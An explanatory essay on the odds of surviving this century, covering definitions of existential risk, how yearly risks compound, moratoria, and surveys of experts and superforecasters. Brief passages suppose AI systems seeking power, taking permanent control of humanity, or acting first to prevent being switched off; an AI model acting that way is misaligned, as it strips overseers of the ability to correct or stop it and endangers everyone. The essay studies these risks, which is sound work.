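# The odds of surviving the next century: great-power war, technology moratoria, and human and artificial intelligence

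## What counts as survival, and how risk adds up over a century

Existential risk is the risk of an event that would end humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell warned of nuclear extinction in the 1950s (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*). The academic field largely began decades later with *Existential Risks* (2002), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom catalogued dangers including asteroid strikes, nuclear war, engineered viruses and badly programmed superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks). The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord brought the subject to a wide readership in *The Precipice* (2020). Both philosophers think that people now pose much more danger to humanity's future than nature does.

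War between great powers and moratoria on technologies could both considerably change the odds of surviving the next century. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022) defines great powers as countries with global interests and the military strength to defend them against rivals. Today these are chiefly the United States, China and Russia. A moratorium is a halt to developing or using a technology. To judge the effect of either, we need to define survival and establish how separate risks combine.

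### Extinction, catastrophe and loss of control

Extinction is the end of the human species, though some surveys define it as a world population below 5,000. The main forecasting surveys define global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would be a little over 800 million people. The 2022 tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* used that threshold. Its participants were subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed perhaps 3 to 6% of the world's population, so a pandemic that killed the same share today would not count as a global catastrophe.

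A catastrophe counts as existential because of its permanence, not its death toll. Bostrom's 2002 paper excludes a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. It also excludes a limited nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan. Ord likewise excludes new dark ages, however terrible.

Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but lose control of their future for good. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord compared the position of humans after advanced AI to that of chimpanzees now, clever animals whose fate depends on a cleverer species.

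These categories overlap. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. He thought the gap between the second and third was much greater than the gap between the first and second, because only the third would end human history. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) makes the same point central to the subject. But a war that killed 99% of people today would leave some 80 million alive, and whether it was an existential catastrophe would depend on what the survivors managed to do next.

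| Event | Extinction | Global catastrophe | Existential catastrophe | Permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War kills 99% of people; the survivors rebuild | No | Yes | No | No |
| War kills 99% of people; the survivors remain foragers for good | No | Yes | Yes | Arguably |
| A virus kills everyone within a year | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, since nobody is left |
| An AI takes control for good; nobody dies | No | No | Yes, on most readings | Yes |
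| People gradually change themselves into a new species | Yes, of *Homo sapiens* | No | No | No |

### Whose potential

The last row depends on who counts as "humanity". Bostrom's 2002 definition covers outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord's definition is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Taken literally, the two definitions differ on a future in which AI outlives humans, because such an AI would be intelligent and from Earth, but not human.

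In practice the gap is narrower, because both philosophers use "humanity" broadly. By 2013 Bostrom was using it to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and held that it need not be a catastrophe if our species altered itself until it could no longer interbreed with present-day people. Ord says in a note, quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, that if people give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" includes them.

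A moral agent, though, is a being that can respond to moral reasons, and a capable machine might not be one. Bostrom's paper lists, among the ways Earth-originating intelligent life could go extinct, a superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. The calculator would presumably still be running, so neither author counts the mere persistence of a machine as survival. The two definitions differ over a species that evolved on Earth after humans had died out. It would be Earth-originating intelligent life, but it would hardly be fulfilling humanity's potential, which is why Convergence Analysis prefers to speak of humanity "or its descendants".

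The meaning of "existential risk" has never fully settled. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, points out that Bostrom's 2002 paper also describes an existential risk as one that imperils "humankind as a whole", and that many people use the term simply for threats to the species. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value, which is the worth of each possible future weighted by its probability. A disaster that left one chance in a thousand of full recovery would, strictly speaking, preserve the potential but destroy nearly all the expected value. I expect most people would call that an existential catastrophe, which favors defining the loss in terms of expected value.

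Taking humans and AI separately gives four possible outcomes at the end of the century:

- Both survive. This includes the futures most people hope for, and also permanent disempowerment, in which humans live on under machines they cannot overrule.
- Only humans survive. A war might destroy the data centers and chip factories, or governments might outlaw advanced AI and make the law stick. How bad this is depends on whether people can rebuild, and on how much of their potential needed AI in the first place.
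- Only AI survives. This is extinction on any survey's count. Whether it is also an existential catastrophe turns on what the machines are like. Whether they could keep power stations and factories going without people is a separate, practical matter.
- Neither survives. A pandemic kills everyone, say, and the machines stop when the electricity does. Nobody disputes how to classify this one.

### From a yearly chance to a century

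A hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is p every year, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through a hundred in a row is (1 − p)^100. The chance of catastrophe at some point in the century is the remainder:

1 − (1 − p)^100

If the yearly risk p is 0.1%, the chance of surviving the century is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, which leaves a risk of 9.5%. If p is 1%, the chance of survival falls to 0.99^100, or about 36.6%, and the risk is 63.4%. Multiplying the yearly risk by a hundred gives 10% and 100%. The first figure is close, but the second is far too high because multiplication adds the full risk of every year, even when the world has already ended in an earlier one.

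Even a small yearly risk becomes large over longer spans. A steady 0.1% a year adds up to 63% over a thousand years and more than 99.99% over ten thousand. This is why Ord's "existential security", as explained in *What is existential security?* (MichaelA, 2020), requires a yearly risk that either keeps falling or stays extremely low.

The formula holds only while the rate is constant. If the rate changes, one multiplies the survival chances for each year instead. Ten years at an annual risk of 1% followed by ninety years at 0.01% give a total risk of 10.4%, close to the 9.5% from a constant 0.1%. The two worlds would need quite different policies, but a single figure for the century doesn't show the difference between them.

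People also easily confuse the risk in one period with the risk over many. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) finds this mistake in arguments for reducing existential risk. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century. Halving it for this century alone raises the chance of surviving the century from 80% to 90%, but it raises the chance of surviving ten centuries only from 10.7% to 12.1%, because the risk in each of the other nine is still 20%.

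Separate dangers combine the same way as separate years. Humanity has to survive all of them, so if two dangers are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more or less likely, the chances of surviving each multiply. Risks of 10% and 5% give a combined risk of 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5%, slightly less than their sum. Two risks of 60% give 84%, whereas adding them would give an impossible 120%.

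In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) show that a small improvement in the odds of surviving one catastrophe can do more good than a much larger improvement in the odds of surviving another. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving a second. Raising the 4% to 9% makes the chance of surviving both 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% makes it only 3.2%. In their first experiment, 783 people divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks. On average, they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks with the worst odds of survival.

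This matters little in practice when risks are small. In an online discussion of the paper, Elga compared two risks, one with a 90% chance of survival and the other with a 99% chance. A small improvement in the first chance is worth only about 10% more than an equal improvement in the second. Anyone who thinks each danger is below 10% can therefore add them up with little error. The assumption that the risks are independent is more troublesome, since a war could plausibly make several other disasters more likely at once.

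### State risks, transition risks and risk factors

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses a distinction from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* between state risks and transition risks. A state risk recurs every year that some condition lasts, so the total risk grows with time. For example, an asteroid may strike in any year, and a nuclear war may break out in any year that nuclear arsenals exist. A transition risk, or step risk, occurs once, during a particular change, and does not grow with time. The standard example is building the first superintelligence.

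The yearly formula suits state risks. A transition risk enters as a single factor, whenever it comes. Let the state risk be 0.1% a year for a century and let one transition carry a 10% chance of catastrophe. Survival is then 0.905 × 0.90, and total risk is 18.6%. (The figures are invented, and they leave out the possibility that McAleese stresses, that a well-behaved superintelligence could put an end to the state risks.)

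Waiting therefore affects the two kinds of risk differently. Every extra year under a state risk adds to the total risk, which is a reason to end the exposure soon. For transition risks, *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, finds no presumption for or against delay, which helps if people use the time to make the change safer but otherwise may not. The distinction is not always sharp. If many developers keep building stronger AI systems for decades, the danger from AI starts to look like a state risk too.

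A risk factor raises the chance of existential catastrophe from other causes, whether or not it could cause one itself. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give the usual example, great-power war, which might push countries toward weapons of mass destruction or toward funding new and worse ones. The Second World War, for instance, led to the development of the atomic bomb. In the conversation with Fitch, Ord guessed that ruling out great-power war would remove perhaps a tenth of the century's existential risk. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* uses the term "security factor" for something that lowers the chance of catastrophe.

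The amount a risk factor adds to total risk is the chance that it occurs multiplied by the difference it makes. Suppose total risk over the century is 10% without a great-power war and 20% with one, and the chance of such a war is 20%. The overall risk is then 0.8 × 10% plus 0.2 × 20%, or 12%. War adds two of those 12 percentage points, even if the fighting itself could never wipe out humanity.

### Kinds of halt

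"Moratorium", "ban" and "pause" refer to different policies, though people often use the words interchangeably. A moratorium stops work on a technology, or its use, for a set time or until some condition is met. A ban has no built-in end. Under a conditional pause, work continues until something triggers a halt, such as a test showing that a system has a dangerous ability. A slowdown lets work continue at a lower pace.

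Bostrom made an early argument for temporarily restricting a dangerous technology rather than banning it. Suppose a laboratory has built a machine that can assemble almost anything atom by atom, and the machine makes destructive self-copying devices much easier to build than defenses against them. Bostrom argued that governments would have to restrict the machine's uses, with thorough monitoring, until the defenses were ready. If nothing else worked, they would have to use force against countries that refused to join.

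In the same paper, Bostrom doubted that a ban on a technology with large commercial potential could be made watertight. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could destroy humanity if the banned technology is a device that copies itself in the wild. His alternative was differential technological development, which means holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up the ones that protect against them, so that vaccines and sensors, for example, arrive before new biological weapons. This changes the order in which technologies arrive and need not stop any of them forever. The approach depends heavily on judging which technologies should come first, and Bostrom at the time thought superintelligence was worth having early because it could help against other dangers.

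A ban that permanently halted technological progress in general could itself be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's classification. One of his classes is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes near the limits of what technology could do, and a stable world regime that blocks further change is one way this could happen. People who see nothing wrong with a modest and lasting human future will not accept this view, so they have one less reason to oppose a ban.

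A ban removes a transition risk for as long as the ban holds, while a moratorium postpones the risk and may reduce it. State risks keep accumulating under either policy, and a dispute over enforcement could make war more likely. A moratorium, like a war, should therefore be judged by how much it changes the chance of existential catastrophe this century from all dangers combined.

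## What experts and forecasters estimate for the century

Judging how much a war or a moratorium changes the odds of survival requires a starting estimate. Humanity has never gone extinct, so there are no past cases to count. The estimates come from asking people, and the best-known answers for this century range from about 1% to 50%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the question. Some people gave the chance that everybody dies, others that a tenth of humanity dies, and others that humans lose control of their future.

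### Early guesses

Aird (2020) collected dozens of these estimates in an online database. In 1996 the philosopher John Leslie put the chance of human extinction over the next five centuries at perhaps 30%, or about 7% per century if the risk is spread evenly. Bostrom (2002) put the chance of an existential disaster at 25% or more, with no end date. A year later the astronomer Martin Rees gave our present civilization no better than even odds of lasting to 2100. His estimate is the most pessimistic of the three, but civilization could collapse while hundreds of millions of people lived on, so one could accept his figure and still think extinction very unlikely.

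*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an early, informal poll of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. Participants gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median estimate for human extinction from any cause was 19%. Among individual causes, superintelligent AI and weapons based on molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) had the highest medians, at 5% each. The median was 4% for all wars combined and 2% for the worst engineered pandemic.

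If the listed dangers were independent, their combined probability would be about 16%. This excludes the separate row for nuclear war, which the row for all wars already covers. Medians for separate questions need not add up exactly, but one would expect a shortfall if participants allowed for unlisted dangers. Several participants added their own, such as a totalitarian world government.

Participants also estimated the chance that each danger would kill at least a billion people, about 15% of humanity in 2008. The median was 5% for natural pandemics, a hundred times the median for extinction, and 30% for wars, about 7.5 times the median for extinction. For AI, the medians for a billion deaths and for extinction were both 5%. The typical participant apparently thought that a superintelligence capable of killing a billion people would probably kill everyone, whereas a war or pandemic on that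 scale would usually leave survivors.

### Ord's table

Many later discussions start from the estimates in Ord's *The Precipice*. These estimates are one philosopher's best guesses at the chance of existential catastrophe by about 2120. Existential catastrophe includes permanent collapse and permanent loss of control as well as extinction. "Unaligned AI" here means AI with goals that conflict with human interests. The last column shows which way Ord thought each risk had moved by early 2024.

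| Cause | Ord's estimate in 2020 | Direction by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Other dangers of human making, including nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | Not discussed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | Mixed |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes | About 1 in 10,000 | Not discussed |
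| All causes | 1 in 6 | No new figure |

The separate rows combine to about 15%. Ord's total is slightly higher, at 1 in 6, or 17%, because he also allows for dangers that nobody has yet foreseen. Unaligned AI makes up more than half of the total, and Ord rates it a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war. Because he offers the figures only as order-of-magnitude estimates, the difference between 1 in 30 and 1 in 50 means very little, though the hundredfold gap between AI and nuclear war is meaningful.

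Ord also gives humanity about an even chance of eventually achieving something close to the best future open to it. If every century carried a 1 in 6 risk, the odds of survival would fall below half within four centuries. For Ord's two estimates to be consistent, the combined risk over all later centuries can be at most 40%, because 0.83 × 0.60 is about 0.50. He must therefore expect the danger to drop steeply once humanity gets through the present period.

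Others made much lower guesses at about the same time. Aird records that the philosopher William MacAskill put existential risk in the twenty-first century at about 1%. In a reply to Ord, James Fodor put the existential risk from unaligned AI at 0.05% over a hundred years, two hundred times lower than Ord's figure. Fodor added that nobody knew enough to estimate such risks sensibly, and offered the number mainly to show how far he and Ord disagreed.

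In February 2024 Ord reassessed four of the dangers in *The Precipice Revisited*, a lecture at an effective altruism conference. He said climate risk had fallen because emissions were no longer heading toward the worst of the standard scenarios, and because climate scientists had narrowed their range for the likely warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Most of the existential risk had come from the top of the earlier range. Nuclear risk had risen with the invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and a collapse in funding for groups that work on disarmament.

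Some changes raised pandemic risk and others lowered it. Governments handled Covid badly and then spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, and AI was starting to make biological expertise easier to obtain. But companies had produced several Covid vaccines within a year, when the previous record for developing a vaccine was ten years.

On AI, Ord welcomed the new attention from governments and worried about the race among the largest technology companies. He was unsure what to make of the shift to language models. Unlike earlier game-playing systems, they learn a great deal about human values from human writing, and in 2024 they were not yet agents that pursued goals. Ord expected people to turn them into agents, and companies have since done so. He gave no new probabilities because he said none of the four had changed very much.

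### The 2022 tournament

Ord's table is limited because it contains one person's opinions about half a dozen fields. The economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock wanted to put the same questions to many people, as Karger explained in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Their Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Roughly half were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. The rest were superforecasters, whose forecasting records came from questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost in a year.

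The organizers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. Everyone then forecast the chance of catastrophe and of extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. They worked in four stages:

- Each participant made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
- Participants joined teams of their own kind, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters, and revised their forecasts.
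- The organizers merged these into mixed teams, whose members argued and revised again.
- Each team read the forecasts of the other teams and made its final changes.

At every stage, participants had to explain their reasoning in writing, and the organizers paid prizes for good explanations. By the end, the explanations totaled more than five million words.

Tournaments normally pay forecasters once the answer is known. This doesn't work for questions about 2100, because the wait is too long, or for extinction, because no one would be alive to be paid. For dates after 2030, the organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a personal forecast and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Participants who predicted those groups' forecasts most accurately got the best scores.

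A participant might believe that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100 but expect the median superforecaster to answer 0.4%. She enters 5% as her own view and 0.4% as her prediction. If the superforecasters' median is 0.38%, she scores well, and her own 5% does not lower her score.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, the case for the method is that if every team thinks the other teams are trying to be accurate, the best way to guess their answer is to work out the accurate answer. Sempere (2022), in *Better scoring rules*, objects that this resembles a Keynesian beauty contest, a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces they think other readers will pick, regardless of their own preferences. A forecaster who knows that the others share a mistaken belief does best by predicting the wrong answer they will give.

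According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, among both experts and superforecasters, those who were better at predicting other participants' answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. I would not give this method's results much weight.

The median expert gave a 20% chance of global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument did not materially change either group's estimates.

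Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%, close to Ord's 0.01%. Karger thinks they agreed because everyone can take a base rate from the geological record. The agreement also means that the experts were not more pessimistic about every risk.

Engineered pathogens have no such record. The organizers left them out of the main tournament because the funders worried about spreading dangerous ideas, but asked about them in a survey afterward. Superforecasters put the chance that engineered pathogens cause extinction by 2100 at 0.01%, more than 300 times lower than Ord's figure. Ord uses a wider definition and a period twenty years longer, but those differences can hardly explain such a large gap.

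### What the tournament found on AI

Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI, measured in percentage points. The expert figures below come from about 30 AI specialists, and the others from 88 superforecasters.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
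| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of a hundred new researchers, among the dangers, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share.

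The AI experts' forecasts of catastrophe imply yearly hazard rates of roughly 0.04% before 2030, 0.24% from 2030 to 2050, and 0.15% after that. The rate rises and then partly falls, as one would expect of a transition risk when the timing of the transition is uncertain. The superforecasters' figures for catastrophe from all causes stay between about 0.10% and 0.16% a year throughout, which looks much more like a state risk.

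Most superforecasters expected AI to keep advancing. Their median date for an advanced AI system, which the organizers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2060, compared with 2046 for the experts. The two groups disagreed far more about what would follow. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

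The less worried participants argued that killing everyone would be difficult in practice, because millions of people live in very remote places and an AI would gain little from hunting them down. They also expected governments to regulate dangerous systems and people to keep AI away from critical infrastructure. The more worried participants replied that AI could use many means, including engineered diseases and weapons not yet invented, and would need to succeed only once. They expected people to hand control to AI because it would be cheaper and faster, and thought an AI might act first to prevent anyone from switching it off.

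In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or that transforms the world to a similar degree. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Beliefs about when AGI will arrive therefore explain part of the disagreement, but the experts' median is still six times the superforecasters' when both groups assume it arrives by 2070.

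A follow-up project brought together 22 people with more extreme views. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25%, and the skeptics put it at 0.1%. After 50 to 100 hours of work each, they had barely converged. Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction or at least halve the population and leave people much worse off. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the two sides disagreed strongly about timing. This matters for decisions about a moratorium because many of the skeptics evidently think the danger is real but distant.

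Some estimates break the problem into steps. Hadshar sets out one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about AI systems that can plan and act strategically. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that building them becomes possible and affordable by 2070, and then an 80% chance of strong incentives to build them. He put the chance that safe versions prove much harder to build than superficially attractive unsafe ones at 40%, and the chance that some of the unsafe ones then seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage at 65%. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so they multiply:

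0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 13.5%

Further steps, from that kind of damage to existential catastrophe, brought Carlsmith's original total down to about 5%. The advantage of this method is that a critic can replace one number and see how the total changes; doubling the 40%, for instance, doubles it.

### The expert panel of 2026

The tournament closed in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

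The researchers asked how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe, with the same threshold as in the 2022 tournament, and wanted separate answers for two imagined worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert answered:

| AI progress to 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
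|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes the risk five times as high over the century and more than twelve times as high up to 2030. In that scenario, the yearly risk is about 0.2% until 2050 and then falls by half.

The researchers also asked about catastrophe from any cause. The median expert put the risk by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. The typical expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. Since AI's risk in the slow scenario is 2%, the total there must be somewhere near 7%, though this is a rough inference because medians do not divide exactly. The risk from other causes is then about 5% in both scenarios, so the experts seem to think that rapid progress adds danger almost entirely through AI. Some of them questioned whether AI risk can be separated from the rest,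 arguing that AI is becoming so entangled with every other route to catastrophe that a major disaster without it is hard to imagine.

The figures are conditional on how fast AI progresses, and the panel has not given the probabilities needed to combine them into a single forecast. A reader who thought the slow and rapid scenarios equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would get a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the average expert predicted that 23% of the panelists would choose the rapid scenario as the best match for the world of 2030. That figure is easy to mistake for the probability of the rapid scenario, but it is a prediction of the panelists' answers.

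*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), an essay on the EA Forum, objects that even the slowest scenario assumes something close to AGI by 2030. If so, the 2% is not an estimate for a world in which AI stalls, let alone one in which governments halt it. The objection was reasonable, but AI has since advanced so quickly that the slow scenario looks much less demanding.

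The panel's figures by 2100 are close to those from 2022. The 2% for slow progress almost matches the superforecasters' 2.13%, and the 10% for rapid progress is near the AI experts' 12%. But the two sides in 2022 probably disagreed about more than the speed of progress, since a sixfold gap remained when the forecasts assumed AGI. The expert groups from 2022 and 2026 also differ in makeup, so the slightly lower figure in 2026 does not show that experts have become less worried.

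*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) shows that superforecasters now expect AGI sooner than they did after the 2022 tournament. The median superforecaster then gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. In spring 2026, superforecasters on the panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, they expected it around 2047. The newer definition is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work, but that can explain only part of such a large shift.

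If AGI has a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, and a 1% chance of causing extinction if it does, it contributes 0.13 percentage points of extinction risk. Panel experts' answers in 2026 imply about a 60% chance of AGI by 2065, which would raise that contribution to 0.6 points. A superforecaster from 2022 who changed only their forecast of when AGI will arrive would have to raise their estimate of extinction risk from AI considerably, but it would still be below the AI experts' 3%.

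Panelists generally agreed that faster AI progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into action before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts and superforecasters both gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but the suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

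### The summit survey of 2026

Far higher figures came from the Summit on Existential Security, a small private gathering for people who lead work on existential risk. In February 2026 the organizers asked those planning to attend: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine of them agreed to make their answers public. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people gave 70% or more.

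The respondents had already decided that the danger was worth devoting their careers to, so high answers are unsurprising. The wording of the question also matters, because it includes futures in which nobody dies. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Some did not think disempowerment was necessarily a catastrophe, and one would not have counted a future in which people deliberately hand over control to successors who share many of their values. Another thought complete extinction would be quite hard to cause, and worried more about the indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapses.

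Respondents' median date for a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, was 2033. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the link was weak.

### Comparing the answers

A person could, without contradiction, estimate a 2% chance of extinction, a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. An AI that took permanent control without killing anyone would count only toward the last estimate. The large forecasting projects therefore leave out one of the outcomes that most worry people at the summit, while counting wars and pandemics from which humanity would recover.

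People sometimes use "catastrophic" for much smaller events. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. According to *New paper*, the post that announced the study, 272 AI experts took part, and an outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused at least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. A single cyberattack could meet this threshold if it caused $100 billion in losses.

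The questions that Ord and the summit's attendees answered are the most relevant for judging a war or a moratorium, because they cover every way humanity could lose its future. But those answers come from one philosopher and 59 invited guests, while the larger and more varied groups answered narrower questions. Rows in the table are directly comparable only if they have the same outcome (first column), cause and end date.

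| Outcome | Who answered | Cause and end date | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Oxford conference participants, 2008 | Any cause, 2100 | 19% |
| Extinction | Tournament experts, 2022 | Any cause, 2100 | 6% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters, 2022 | Any cause, 2100 | 1% |
| Extinction | AI experts, 2022 | AI, 2100 | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters, 2022 | AI, 2100 | 0.38% |
| Existential catastrophe | Ord, 2020 | Any cause, 2120 | 1 in 6 |
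| Existential catastrophe | Ord, 2020 | Unaligned AI, 2120 | 1 in 10 |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 59 summit attendees, 2026 | Any cause, 2100 | 25% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Tournament experts, 2022 | Any cause, 2100 | 20% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters, 2022 | Any cause, 2100 | 9% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | LEAP experts, 2026 | Any cause, 2100, if AI progress is rapid | 15% |
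| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | LEAP experts, 2026 | AI, 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | LEAP experts, 2026 | AI, 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
| End of present civilization | Rees, 2003 | Any cause, 2100 | 50% or more |
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | LEAP experts, 2026 | AI, 2050 | 62% |

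## How far those estimates can be trusted

The estimates for natural dangers have by far the best evidence behind them. Humans have survived asteroids, volcanoes and disease throughout their existence, which limits how high the risk from them can be. There is no comparable record for nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or advanced AI, so readers can check those estimates only indirectly, by looking at how well the forecasters predicted smaller events and how much the estimates change with who is asked and how the questions are worded.

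### The ceiling on natural extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly rate of natural extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). For a rate of 0.000069, or about 1 in 14,000, this gives:

e^(−0.000069 × 200,000) = e^(−13.8) ≈ 0.000001

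The upper limit excludes any extinction rate that would have given humans less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long. A looser standard excludes any rate that would have made that chance less than 1 in 10. Using older fossils, or the record of the whole genus *Homo*, reduces the upper limit further.

| Record of survival | Highest yearly risk, 1 in 10 standard | Highest yearly risk, one in a million standard |
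|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, older fossils, 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

A yearly risk of 1 in 870,000 comes to about 0.01% per century, the same as Ord's estimate for natural causes. The tournament participants' 0.004% is below every ceiling in the table.

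Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, reach a much weaker limit with a simpler method. They use Laplace's rule of succession, under which an event that has not happened in n trials has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next. They count 100 centuries without extinction, so the rule gives a 1/102 chance, or just under 1%, of extinction in the next century. With 2,000 centuries, it gives 0.05%.

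One objection to this calculation is that only survivors can do it. If a species needs a long time to develop science, its scientists will always find a long record of survival, however dangerous their world is.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply with a model in which science arrives by chance. If extinction came after a thousand years on average and science normally took a million years to appear, nearly every species would die out before developing science. The rare exceptions would develop it unusually fast, after about a thousand years, so their scientists would find a short record of survival. Humanity's record is long, which is evidence against such a high extinction rate even after allowing for this selection effect. In this model, selection raises the upper limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two.

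The reply fails if science always takes a fixed time to develop, say 195,000 years. The authors think this implausible, since some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe. They also compared their upper limit with evidence that depends little on human survival. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million years. That rate and the extinction rates of other mammals are both well below the limit.

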